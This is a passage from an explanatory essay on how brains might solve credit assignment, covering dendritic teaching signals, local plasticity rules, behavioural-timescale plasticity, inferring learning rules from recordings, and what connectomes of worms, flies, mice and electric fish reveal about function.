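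Predictive coding uses only local information to change the weights, but the settling process still sends the output error back through w₂, so the symmetry problem returns. The activities also have to settle before the weights change much, which takes time.

### Reward as the only signal

The brain may not need individual errors at all. It could broadcast one signal for success or failure, as the neuromodulator dopamine seems to do, and combine it with a record that each synapse keeps of its recent activity. This record is called an eligibility trace:

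Δw = η × (reward − usual reward) × trace

The trace rises when the neurons on both sides of the synapse are active and then decays. If it halves every second, a synapse active two seconds before a reward changes a quarter as much as one active when the reward came. A better reward than usual strengthens the recently active synapses, and a worse one weakens them.

The rule can follow the gradient on average if neurons vary their activity at random, because synapses whose random changes tend to help also tend to strengthen. But when many neurons vary together, the resulting updates are as noisy as those from nudging all of a network's weights at once. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, calls this kind of learning inefficient because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal."

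Dendrites might make such a rule more powerful. A single ordinary unit cannot respond to a red circle and a blue square but ignore a red square and a blue circle. Both pairs use the same four inputs (red, blue, circle and square), so the unit's two weighted sums have the same total for each pair. They cannot both exceed the threshold for one pair and both fall short for the other. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* (2025) describes a model neuron whose branches respond nonlinearly, so one branch can detect the red circle and another the blue square. The model learned a problem of this kind from local calcium and reward, with performance of about 90% before the modellers let its inhibitory synapses learn too. The simulation shows that the rule could work, but not that real neurons use it.

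### Teaching signals for individual neurons

If the brain learns from one broadcast signal, every neuron should get the same message, whereas anything like backpropagation would give each neuron a message that depends on its own contribution. Testing these predictions in an animal used to be impossible because nobody knew how any particular neuron contributed to a behaviour.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got around this by deciding the contributions themselves. (The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and these details come from the preprint.) They recorded from layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of six mice and picked eight or ten neurons per mouse. A random number generator put half of them in a group called P+ and half in a group called P−. A computer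 used their activity to rotate a striped pattern on a screen:

signal = average activity of P+ − average activity of P−

The mouse got sugar water if the signal reached a target within 28 seconds. With four neurons in each group, one more unit of activity in a P+ neuron raises the signal by a quarter, and one more in a P− neuron lowers it by the same amount. An individual teaching signal should therefore have opposite signs in the two groups, while a broadcast one should have the same sign in both.

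The researchers set the target so that a mouse would succeed about half the time without learning. From the ninth day of training, average accuracy stayed above 75%. The mice improved mostly by reducing activity in their P− neurons, while P+ activity stayed about the same.

To look for teaching signals, the researchers measured calcium, which rises with activity, at two points on each neuron's apical trunk. They used the point near the cell body as a proxy for the cell body. The two points were usually active together, so the researchers fitted a line that predicted the size of an event at the far point from its size at the near point, then subtracted the prediction from the actual size to get a residual. If the line predicts 1.5 and the event at the far point reaches 1.8, the residual is +0.3, which suggests extra input to the dendrite.

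In all six mice, residuals were relatively high in P+ neurons and low in P− neurons when the error was shrinking, and the pattern reversed when the error was growing. The pattern persisted when Francioni and colleagues considered only neurons whose cell-body activity was the same in both conditions. This addresses the concern that the pattern merely reflects P+ neurons being more active while the error shrinks, since their activity is what shrinks it.

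The residuals also contained a little information about whether a trial succeeded. A classifier using them distinguished successful from unsuccessful trials with 57% accuracy in the two seconds before the outcome and 63% in the two seconds after, compared with 50% by chance.

In a second group of mice, the researchers used light to switch on inhibitory neurons that act on the apical dendrites. This removed the opposite signals and disrupted learning. It also made the inhibited neurons less active overall, which alone could have made the task harder. The researchers partly corrected for this by setting the target from a baseline recorded with the light on. But the inhibition must also have disturbed whatever else those dendrites do.

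This is the best evidence so far that neurons in the cortex receive individual signals suited to learning, and it counts against broadcast reward as the whole explanation. It does not establish that the cortex uses backpropagation, because the residuals followed how fast the error was changing, while backpropagation sends back the error itself. Francioni and colleagues think their data might also fit target propagation, in which feedback gives each layer an activity to aim for. They also say that the signals might support the current computation instead of changing synapses, and that nobody knows where in the brain they come from.

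### Two rules in one neuron

In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) looked directly at which synapses strengthened in a different kind of cell, the layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons of the motor cortex. Mice learned over two weeks to press a lever when they heard a tone (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). The researchers used one sensor to detect the chemical signal arriving at individual synapses and another to track the neuron's own activity.

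Synapses on the basal dendrites strengthened if they were active when the neuron fired, much as Hebb had proposed. Synapses on the apical dendrites strengthened if they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses, whatever the neuron was doing. In simplified form:

basal: Δw ∝ (activity of the synapse) × (firing of the neuron)

apical: Δw ∝ (activity of the synapse) × (activity of nearby synapses)

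To check this, the researchers stopped some neurons from firing. Strengthening declined in those neurons' basal dendrites but continued as before in their apical dendrites. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations alone, because the two formulas predict different results when firing stops.

Experiments by Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) also suggest that the parts of a neuron can change separately. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, they trained mice to fear a sound and found that responses to sounds increased in the tips of the apical dendrites but not in the basal dendrites. They measured responses in the auditory cortex, whereas Wright and colleagues followed single synapses in the motor cortex, so the two results don't conflict.

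If one neuron uses two rules, looking for a single learning rule for the whole brain may be a mistake. A list of the rules and where each applies could still be short. But Wright and colleagues studied one type of neuron in one brain area, so nobody knows how long the list would be.

Neither rule includes an error, so it is hard to see how they solve credit assignment. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Takaki Komiyama says the discovery "fundamentally changes the way we understand" how the brain solves it. That seems too strong, because the experiment identified which local events predict strengthening but did not show how changes in synapses improve the mouse's lever pressing. An error could still act indirectly, for instance by affecting which neurons fire.

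A rule without an error term may also have an objective. For a linear unit with output y = wx, the slope of ½y² with respect to w is x × y, so Hebb's rule is gradient ascent on the squared output. Baronig and Legenstein (2024), in *Context association in pyramidal neurons through local synaptic plasticity in apical dendrites*, started with a loss for associating context, which arrives at the apical dendrite, with sensory features, which mostly arrive at the basal ones. They then derived a rule for the apical synapses from that loss. Someone who observed only the rule in operation might not realise that it minimises a loss.

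### Plasticity over seconds

In the classic Hebbian experiments, a synapse changed only if the two neurons it connected fired within tens of milliseconds of each other. Animals usually have to link events that are further apart in time. A mouse running at 20 centimetres a second, for example, covers only 4 millimetres in 20 milliseconds.

In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, researchers have found a form of plasticity that works over seconds, called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP). Some hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular location, and others are silent. A silent neuron can become a place cell after a single plateau potential, a large and prolonged rise in its voltage. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* (2025) notes that experimenters can produce the same effect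 at any location they choose by artificially exciting the cell. This evidence is unusually direct because the timing of the stimulation determines where the cell will fire.

An eligibility trace could explain the long window. Each active synapse would keep a trace, as in the reward rule, and the plateau would replace the reward. With a trace that halves every second, a synapse active 60 centimetres before the mouse reached the plateau's location would still get an eighth of the full change. Synapses active shortly after the plateau can change too, so the plateau must leave a trace of its own. According to *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* (2025), a second plateau at a nearby location moves the place field there, while one far enough away adds another field. The same paper says the biological mechanism remains unclear.

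Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) can store something new after one event, whereas gradient descent changes many weights slightly over many examples. BTSP also differs from Hebb's rule. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (2025) describes a change that depends on when the input was active relative to a gating signal from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, and not on when the receiving neuron fired.

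*The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026) calls plateaus instructive signals, but the 2025 model treats their timing as approximately random and independent of what the animal is doing. A random signal carries no information about whether a neuron made an error. It could still help memory by selecting a different set of neurons to store each event, and the model does store memories that a partial cue can retrieve. If the model is right, BTSP records what happened, and some other process must correct mistakes.

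BTSP can also form responses to things other than places. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2026) reported large plateau-like events in neurons while mice learned a memory task with odours, and the neurons afterwards responded to particular odours. When the researchers triggered such events in single neurons with light, new odour responses followed. Inhibiting one part of the entorhinal cortex made the events rarer, and inhibiting another part made them less likely to produce a response. This suggests that the brain controls when plateaus occur and how much effect they have, so their timing may be less random than the simple model assumes. Whether BTSP operates in the rest of the brain is still unknown.

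### Identifying a rule from recordings

Watching individual synapses is slow and difficult. It would be easier to record many neurons during learning and work out which learning rule could have produced the changes in their activity. Nayebi and colleagues tested whether this is possible in artificial networks, where they already knew the learning rule.

Researchers trained 1,056 networks with four learning rules. Two were standard versions of gradient descent. One used momentum, which averages recent steps, and the other, Adam, also adjusts the step size of each weight. The remaining two rules were feedback alignment and information alignment. The networks covered ten architectures and four tasks, including recognising photographs and speech. At 21 points during training, the researchers computed simple statistics, such as averages and variances, for each layer's weights, its activations,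 and how strongly its output changed with its input.

They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these histories. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right more than 99% of the time for every rule, compared with 25% for guessing. A linear classifier did much worse, correctly identifying only 42% of the examples from Adam. The random forest did nearly as well on architectures that were not in its training data. It did worse on tasks that were left out of its training data, especially when it was trained on networks that learned with labels and tested on networks that learned without them.

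An experimenter never has such complete data, so Nayebi and colleagues added noise and hid most of the units. For this test, they used one architecture and asked only whether the rule was feedback alignment or information alignment, so guessing would give 50%:

| What they measured | All units, no noise | All units, most noise | 0.003% of units, no noise | 0.003% of units, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
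| Weights | 89% | 70% | 74% | 52% |
| Activations | 86% | 77% | 84% | 82% |
| Change in output with input | 95% | 88% | 44% | 48% |

Nayebi and colleagues estimate that current electrode recordings cover roughly the smallest fraction, 0.003%. At that level, activations are clearly the best choice, although they are the least informative measurement when every unit is available without noise. Weights, which correspond to synaptic strengths, were of little use when noise and missing units were combined, even though they seem the natural thing to measure because the learning rule acts on them.

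The classifier also did better when the same number of measurements were taken 25 epochs apart instead of 5. When trained only on the early part of learning, it did badly on later parts. Nayebi and colleagues recommend recording several hundred neurons at wide intervals for the whole time an animal learns.

This recommendation is practical, but the experiment was easier than identifying a real brain's learning rule. The classifier had to choose among four rules, and the correct one was always among them. It would still have picked one of the four if it had been given recordings from a brain that used a fifth rule, or two rules in different dendrites. It was also trained on hundreds of networks whose rules the researchers knew, and there is no collection of brains with known rules to train on.

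Recordings from animals have so far not singled out one learning rule. Nayebi and colleagues describe two attempts to identify the rule from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. In 2015, Lim and colleagues inferred a Hebbian-type rule from the neurons' responses to new and familiar images. They had assumed that type of rule and a particular pattern of connections, so the data determined only the details. In 2020, Kunin and colleagues compared networks trained with different rules against the average responses of such neurons in adult animals. Many kinds of rule fitted equally well, even with the architecture fixed. These recordings came from animals passively looking at images, after most of the relevant learning was over. The result suggests that researchers need recordings made during learning, but it doesn't show that identifying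 the rule is impossible.

Two rules can agree on some data for purely mathematical reasons. Take a linear neuron with one input, y = wx, and compare these two:

rule A: Δw = η × x × y

rule B: Δw = η × w × x²

Rule A is Hebb's rule. In rule B, the change depends on the synapse's strength and input, not on the neuron's output. With only one input, y = wx, so the two formulas always give the same change and no amount of recording could tell them apart. Adding a second input distinguishes them. If both inputs are 1 and the weights are 0.5 and 1, the output is 1.5. Rule A then raises both weights by 1.5η, while rule B raises them by 0.5η and 1η.

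A more flexible method is to write the rule as a general formula with many adjustable terms and fit those terms to data. In *Model Based Inference of Synaptic Plasticity Rules*, Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024) did this with the choices of fruit flies that were learning which odours led to a reward. The fit improved when they included a term for active forgetting. Encouragingly, the flies' behaviour alone was enough to favour one kind of rule over another. But *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* (Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) shows in simulations that quite different rules can produce the same activity. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a rule unless someone has also tried the alternatives and, preferably, found an experiment for which the rules predict different results. Wright and colleagues' test of blocking a neuron's firing is a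 good example of such an experiment.

### Marblestone's case for innate objectives

Adam Marblestone, lead author of the 2016 paper, thinks neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have neglected the brain's objectives. He argued this in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, while discussing how people learn so much from far less data than a language model needs. Machine-learning researchers like simple objectives, such as predicting the next token, but Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain complicated ones. Together, these would work as a curriculum, so that each area learns what it needs at the right time.

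Evolution could not have prepared for most of what people care about. Marblestone gives the example of his own embarrassment at the thought that the AI researcher Yann LeCun might hear him describe LeCun's theory badly. No gene can refer to LeCun or to podcasts. To explain such reactions, Marblestone draws on Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem has innate responses and its own crude senses. For example, the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can detect faces and threats without the cortex.

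Suppose something small and dark skitters towards a person, who flinches. Part of the Learning Subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active just before. If s is 1 when the person flinches and 0 otherwise, xᵢ are the learned features and p = Σ wᵢxᵢ is the prediction, a simple rule would be:

Δwᵢ = η × (s − p) × xᵢ

The features can include the sight of a spider, the word "spider" or a room where spiders live. After some learning, hearing that there is a spider on one's back is enough to trigger the prediction, even though people have no innate response to that sentence. Similarly, a predictor of innate social responses could pick out the learned features that matter for status or friendship, including those that represent LeCun.

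This would also make credit assignment easier. Innate circuits give each predictor its own target, so its error doesn't need to travel back through many layers. Marblestone suggests that the cortex might need only a poor version of backpropagation that works over a few layers.

Patel objected that the brain might differ from machines because it represents inputs in a way that lets sights, sounds and words mix more easily, rather than because of its reward functions. Marblestone conceded that this was possible and mentioned researchers who think the architecture matters more. Doris Tsao, for example, has ideas for vision systems that would need less training because their design assumes that objects have surfaces and hide one another. On that view, most of what evolution supplies is in the wiring, just as convolution supplies some of what an image network would otherwise have to learn.

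The brain's training recipe may be longer than Lillicrap and Kording hoped. Marblestone compares the brain's innate objectives to "a lot of Python code". If he is right, neuroscientists will have to work out many objectives, one at a time.

The theory is also hard to test. Marblestone calls Byrnes's work very speculative and admits that it is difficult to say what the next experiment should be. Newborn animals have plenty of innate responses, but nobody has shown that these responses train the cortex in the way Byrnes describes, or that they explain more of human learning than the architecture does. Marblestone says that the questions about learning rules, objectives and representations are "all commingled", partly because nobody knows how the relevant brain areas are connected.

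## Wiring patterns in the brain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and follow every neuron from slice to slice, now mostly with the help of artificial neural networks. They can do this without knowing what learning rule produced the connections, but working out what the tissue does is harder than mapping it.

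### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses. Sydney Brenner's group published its wiring in 1986, after about a decade of mostly manual work. Forty years later, nobody can use that map to calculate what a worm will do next. Jain and Lichtman (2026) write in *From Pixels to Minds* that the map was part of an ambitious plan to relate the worm's genes, nervous system and behaviour, but that nobody has since managed to do so. They attribute this to the complexity that results when evolution keeps accidental tweaks, which are hard to reverse-engineer.

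Size alone can't be the problem. The MOS 6502 processor has more than ten times as many transistors as the worm has neurons, yet a wiring diagram made from photographs was enough to simulate the chip and run video games on it. Engineers already knew how a transistor behaves, but nobody understands the worm's neurons and synapses as completely.

Suppose neuron A excites neurons B and C, and B also connects to C. If B excites C, then C responds for as long as A is active. If B inhibits C strongly enough, C responds only briefly, until the slower signal through B cancels the direct one. Both circuits have the same wiring diagram. Ten connections that could each be excitatory or inhibitory allow 1,024 combinations, without counting differences in strength.

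Researchers can estimate the strength of a connection from the number of synapses between the two neurons, and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from the chemical transmitter that the sending neuron releases. The review *Connectomes* warns that the relation between synapse count and strength is poorly understood and may not be linear. The same transmitter can also excite one neuron and inhibit another, depending on the receptor, as glutamate does in fruit flies.

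Neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses, and no wiring diagram includes these signals. In 2023, Randi and colleagues measured the effect of these signals in the worm by using light to activate neurons one at a time and recording how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring. Some neurons responded within a second to others they weren't directly connected to, and experiments with mutant worms indicated that signals outside synapses were partly responsible. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

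The map has still been useful for narrower questions. In the 1980s, Martin Chalfie and colleagues worked out the circuit that makes a worm back away from a touch on the head by combining the map with experiments in which they killed individual neurons with a laser. They had a specific behaviour to explain and used the map to choose which neurons to test.

### A ring of neurons that stores heading

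Fruit flies provide a clearer success, because theorists had described the circuit before anyone mapped it. In the 1990s, they asked how an animal could remember which way it was facing. They proposed a ring of neurons, each with its own preferred heading, in which neurons with similar headings excite each other and neurons with opposite headings inhibit each other. In a simple linear version with N neurons, the weight from neuron j to neuron i is:

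Wᵢⱼ = (2/N) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the preferred heading of neuron i. With eight neurons spaced 45 degrees apart, the weight between neighbours is 0.18 and the weight between opposite neurons is −0.25. If the animal faces in direction φ and each neuron's activity is cos(θⱼ − φ), the total input to neuron i is:

Σ Wᵢⱼ cos(θⱼ − φ) = cos(θᵢ − φ)

The activity therefore reproduces itself, whatever φ is, and the ring remembers the heading without further input. To update the heading during a turn, the ring needs another set of connections with the weights shifted by an angle δ. These move the peak of activity from φ to φ + δ. (Real neurons cannot have negative activity, so realistic models are nonlinear.)

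In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from a ring-shaped region in the fly's brain and found a single bump of activity that moved around the ring as the fly turned and persisted in darkness. Later maps of the region showed wiring much like that in the theory, including inhibition between opposite headings and two sets of offset connections, one for each direction of turning.

The wiring explains how the bump can stay in place and how it moves, but researchers already knew what to look for from the theory and where the ring was from recordings. More recent work has started with the wiring diagram. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) used wiring to predict what visual information the navigation system receives. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) made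 riskier predictions. He used the wiring of the fly's optic lobe to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for recognising form and respond to the orientation of lines. He left these predictions for later experiments to test.

### Training a network with the fly's wiring

Most circuits have no existing theory to compare with the map. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used a task in place of a theory. They built a model with the measured connections of the fly's motion-detecting pathways, then trained the unknown connection strengths until the model could detect motion.

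The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The strength of each connection is:

w = α × sign × number of synapses

The sign is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. Training adjusts α, which is the same for all connections between the same two cell types. If α is 0.02, a connection with five synapses has a strength of 0.1 and one with ten has 0.2. Training also sets each cell type's response speed and resting voltage.

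The fly's visual system consists of hundreds of repeated columns, which the researchers treated as identical. Their calculations show how much each piece of anatomical knowledge reduces the number of parameters:

| Assumption added at each step | Parameters to estimate |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| Connections are the same in every column | 3.0 million |
| Connections reach at most five columns | 385,000 |
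| Only the 604 observed pairs of cell types connect | 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model on clips from an animated film to estimate the direction and speed of motion at each point in the image. A small decoding network converted the neurons' activity into an estimate. It received the activity at only one instant, so it could not detect motion by itself. The researchers used gradient descent to find suitable connection strengths, without claiming that flies do the same.

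The researchers trained 50 models without using any recordings of neural activity. They focused on the ten that did the task best and compared the predicted responses with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. The models' median prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established it, and the best single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the main cells that send them input have no preferred direction.

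Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of this information to see which mattered. Models with the full wiring but random strengths still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but direction preferences poorly. Models trained on the task did badly if they included only which cell types connect, without the signs, the synapse counts or the connections between individual cells. The signs were enough to predict preferences for light or dark. The connections between individual cells, without synapse counts, were enough to predict which cells prefer some direction of motion, but not which direction they prefer.

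All of these controls kept at least the list of connected cell types, so none removed the measured wiring entirely. The researchers also trained an ordinary convolutional network without the wiring, but only to measure how well a network could do the task. Its units don't correspond to particular fly neurons, so nobody could compare them one by one with recordings. The wiring-based model also used other information. Most of its connection signs came from data on gene activity, and the researchers chose a motion task because they already knew that these pathways detect motion.

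Wiring and task together did not always determine how a cell responded. T4c cells in real flies respond to upward motion, but across the 50 models, some had T4c cells that preferred upward motion, some downward, and some neither. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward models and 5.316 for the downward ones, a difference of less than 0.4%. The downward models also swapped the light and dark preferences of two cell types that inhibit T4 cells. Knowing the real direction preference of T4c was therefore enough to pick out the models that also had the right preferences for those two cell types. With a model of the whole circuit, researchers can use recordings from a few cells to infer the properties of others.

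Sparse wiring seems to make a network's activity easier to predict from its connections. In a separate test, Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise digits, then tried to predict the activity of their units from the connections and the task. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when each network had 10% of its possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80%. When they also used rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

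### Motifs in a whole brain

The fly is also the most complex animal whose whole brain researchers have mapped, according to *A Complex Network-Based Approach for Detecting and Characterizing Power Neurons in Drosophila*. The 2024 map of the adult brain has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes a search of this map for every pattern of two or three neurons. If one neuron connects to another, there is about a 14% chance that the second connects back. The chance that one randomly chosen neuron connects to another is only about 0.016%, so two-way connections are far more common than they would be if neurons connected at random.

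Part of this excess could arise because neighbouring neurons have more opportunities to connect in both directions. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* tests a similar explanation for connections between brain regions, using a model in which the number of connections falls exponentially with length. In the fly, the decay rate is about 20 per millimetre, so connections that are a tenth of a millimetre longer are about seven times rarer. This rule alone reproduced the numbers of one-way links, two-way links and triangular motifs among regions.

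In the fly's brain, the largest group of regions that all connect to one another contains 43 of the 75 regions. The distance-based model produced too few large groups like this, so they are better evidence than triangles of something beyond geometry. Because the test covered only connections between regions, it doesn't show that distance explains the motifs formed by individual neurons.

Even an unusual pattern may have no obvious function. Earlier analyses of the fly's wiring found short paths between almost any two neurons, but these may not let signals spread easily through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models how activity would change over time and finds that small, mostly independent groups of neurons best describe the modelled activity. Stimulating one group in the model has little effect on the rest. Signals may fade even along a short path.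 If each of four connections in a chain passes on a tenth of the signal it receives, only one part in 10,000 reaches the end.

A newer map covers both the fly's brain and its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* (2026) reports that sensory neurons in a body part mainly influence the motor neurons of the same part, forming local feedback loops. Long-range neurons link these loops into groups associated with particular behaviours. These findings are more informative about function than a table of motif counts, because the researchers knew which neurons were sensory, which were motor, and which body part each served.

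### Whether similar neurons connect in the mouse

Researchers have combined wiring maps with recordings of neural activity from the same mouse brain tissue, though they have not mapped a whole mouse brain. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset covering about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. They recorded an estimated 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched films, then imaged the tissue with electron microscopy.

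In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the dataset to test whether neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. They studied 148 neurons whose outgoing branches people had checked by hand, and 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them. To measure similarity, they trained a network to reproduce each recorded neuron's responses, ran 250 new film clips through it, and calculated the correlation between the simulated responses of each pair of neurons. The main results also held when they used the recorded responses instead.

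Ding and colleagues tested whether axons connect selectively to similar neurons or grow into an area full of them and then connect at random. They compared connected pairs with near misses, in which the axon of one neuron came within five thousandths of a millimetre of another's dendrite but formed no synapse. Connected pairs had more similar responses than near misses, which in turn had more similar responses than neurons in the same area that never came close. The pattern held within and between visual areas.

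They also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Neurons that matched in either way tended to have axons and dendrites that ran close together over longer distances. But once two neurons were close, only similarity in what they responded to made a synapse more likely.

The correlation between response similarity and synapse size was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. With 6,608 pairs, a correlation this small can be statistically reliable but still useless for predicting the size of a particular synapse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* confirms the connection rule with other measures of similarity, using 19 sending neurons and 570 receiving ones. Its data come from the same mouse, so it doesn't show that the rule holds in other animals.

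Hebb's rule would explain why neurons with similar responses connect, because they are often active together. A synapse also makes the receiving neuron respond a little more like the sending one, so the connection could cause some of the similarity. A wiring map made at one moment can't separate these two effects.

Ding and colleagues also trained an artificial network of 1,000 recurrently connected units to classify images. Training produced a preference for connections between similar units, which the researchers had not built in. Removing connections between similar units harmed performance more than removing random connections of the same strength. This suggests that the pattern is useful. But training a network to reduce its errors can also produce it, which weakens the argument for Hebb's rule.

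### A circuit that learns to ignore the fish's own signals

Researchers are most likely to connect wiring to learning when they already know the learning rule. Weakly electric fish sense nearby objects through electric fields, but their own electric pulses also excite their sensors. The electrosensory lobe, a brain region built much like the cerebellum, learns to predict and cancel this disturbance.

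Earlier experiments had found an anti-Hebbian rule there. Synapses carrying information about the fish's own pulse weaken when the receiving neuron responds too strongly, and strengthen when it responds too weakly. In simplified form:

Δw = −η × (activity before the synapse) × (response above baseline)

Suppose each pulse initially raises a neuron's response by 10, the incoming signal is 1 and η is 0.1. Each pulse then reduces the remaining unwanted response by a tenth, to 3.5 after ten pulses and 1.2 after twenty. If prey adds 2, it raises the response from 10 to 12 before learning and from 1.2 to 3.2 after twenty pulses. The neuron needs no separate error signal because the predictable part of its response serves as the error.

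The real circuit has several layers that learn. In *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish*, Muller, Zadina and colleagues (2019) found that neurons in an intermediate layer can learn without disturbing the signals they send, because inputs that drive learning affect spikes in their dendrites and axons differently. They also found that connections depend on what neurons learn rather than on which sensory signals they respond to most strongly. The wiring therefore helps credit assignment by matching each learning neuron to the output neurons that need its correction.

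Perks, Petkova and colleagues (2026) mapped the lobe's cell types and synapses in *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*. They found highly organised forward and recurrent connections that cancel predictable input. Their model shows how this wiring lets the circuit form predictions in several places, and how these can stay fast and accurate while the circuit keeps learning. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute (2026) contrasts this with AI models, which can lose much of what they had learned when they learn something new.

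The study by Perks and colleagues comes closer than most connectome studies to finding a learning mechanism in the wiring. But they also constrained their model with earlier electrical recordings, and the plasticity rule came from decades of experiments. The anatomy showed where the corrections go, but it could not have shown that the synapses weaken when the response is too strong.

*Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (Dorrell and Latham, 2026) describes the same layout in the cerebellum, part of the hippocampus and the insect smell system. In each, a relatively small set of inputs spreads out to a much larger layer before the circuit classifies them. If only the output synapses learn, this is lazy training, with the wiring into the larger layer supplying the fixed features. That wiring then determines how learning transfers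 between inputs. Suppose two smells each activate ten cells in the larger layer, and three of those cells respond to both. An update that changes the output for one smell by 1 then changes the output for the other by 0.3.

### The genomic bottleneck

Many animals can do much soon after birth, so some useful wiring must develop without much experience. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in 2019 that the genome cannot specify this wiring as a list of connections. Such a list would need about 37 bits per synapse, enough to identify one of 100 billion neurons, and the human genome is too small to hold even one bit per synapse. Any innate wiring must therefore follow much shorter rules, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

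The argument doesn't apply to the worm. Identifying one of 302 neurons takes 9 bits, so a list of 7,000 destinations would need about 63,000 bits, far fewer than the roughly 200 million in the worm's genome. The argument also doesn't show how much of a mammal's wiring is innate, because learning could supply most of the detail.

Cell types are one possible solution to the bottleneck. If the genome specifies which types connect, 64 types need at most 4,096 (64²) rules, however many neurons there are. For example, the fly model's 1.5 million connections come from 2,355 synapse counts and 604 signs, repeated across the visual field.

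In his interview with Patel, Marblestone suggests that cells could follow such rules if different types made different surface proteins and a synapse formed when the right two types met. He also cites gene-activity surveys of the mouse brain that found many more unusual cell types in the regions he associates with innate responses than in the cortex. He thinks the innate circuits need many special rules, while the cortex mostly repeats one plan and learning fills in the detail. The surveys count cell types but don't show how they connect, so they support only part of this explanation.

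In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether artificial networks could pass through a similar bottleneck. They gave each unit a binary label and trained a small "genomic" network to produce the weight between any two units from their labels. For example, a layer connecting 1,024 units to another 1,024 has about a million weights. Each label needs 10 bits, so the genomic network has 20 inputs. With 50 hidden units and one output, it has 1,101 parameters, about 950 times fewer than the layer.

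They compressed standard networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any further training, the regenerated networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. They also learned new tasks more easily than networks that started without this inheritance, but only on complex problems.

The experiment shows that useful wiring can have a compact description, but the researchers found that description with gradient descent, whereas evolution works by mutation and selection. Like other compressed networks, a genomic network is also a list of unexplained numbers. Even if 1,101 weights imply the rule "Mi4 cells inhibit T4 cells", a person can't learn the rule by reading them.

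### Where wiring explains more

Cell types make wiring diagrams more useful for brains than for most artificial networks. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged their model's cell types into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed groups, its predictions became about as poor as with random connection strengths. In a language model, all the units in a feed-forward layer start with the same nonlinear function and the same possible connections. Training may produce families of units, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but researchers have to discover them.

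Xiao-Jing Wang (2026), in *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, recommends building cell types and measured connections into models for this reason. Researchers match the layers of ordinary deep networks to brain areas by best fit, which leaves the correspondence uncertain. In a connectome-based model, the areas correspond to the brain's from the start. Wang describes a network with one excitatory and three inhibitory cell types that learned to sort cards by a changing rule. When the modellers switched off one inhibitory type, the network's performance fell to chance. This result is easy to interpret, but the modellers had built the cell types and their arrangement into the network beforehand.

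Innate circuits also suit this approach because evolution shaped them and most members of a species share similar versions. A wiring map of one fly can therefore help explain another fly's vision. Two language models trained from different random seeds may have no matching units, although broader patterns can still recur. Brains are also sparsely connected, which makes each connection more informative. In a dense artificial layer, every input connects to every output, so we learn almost nothing from knowing that two units connect.

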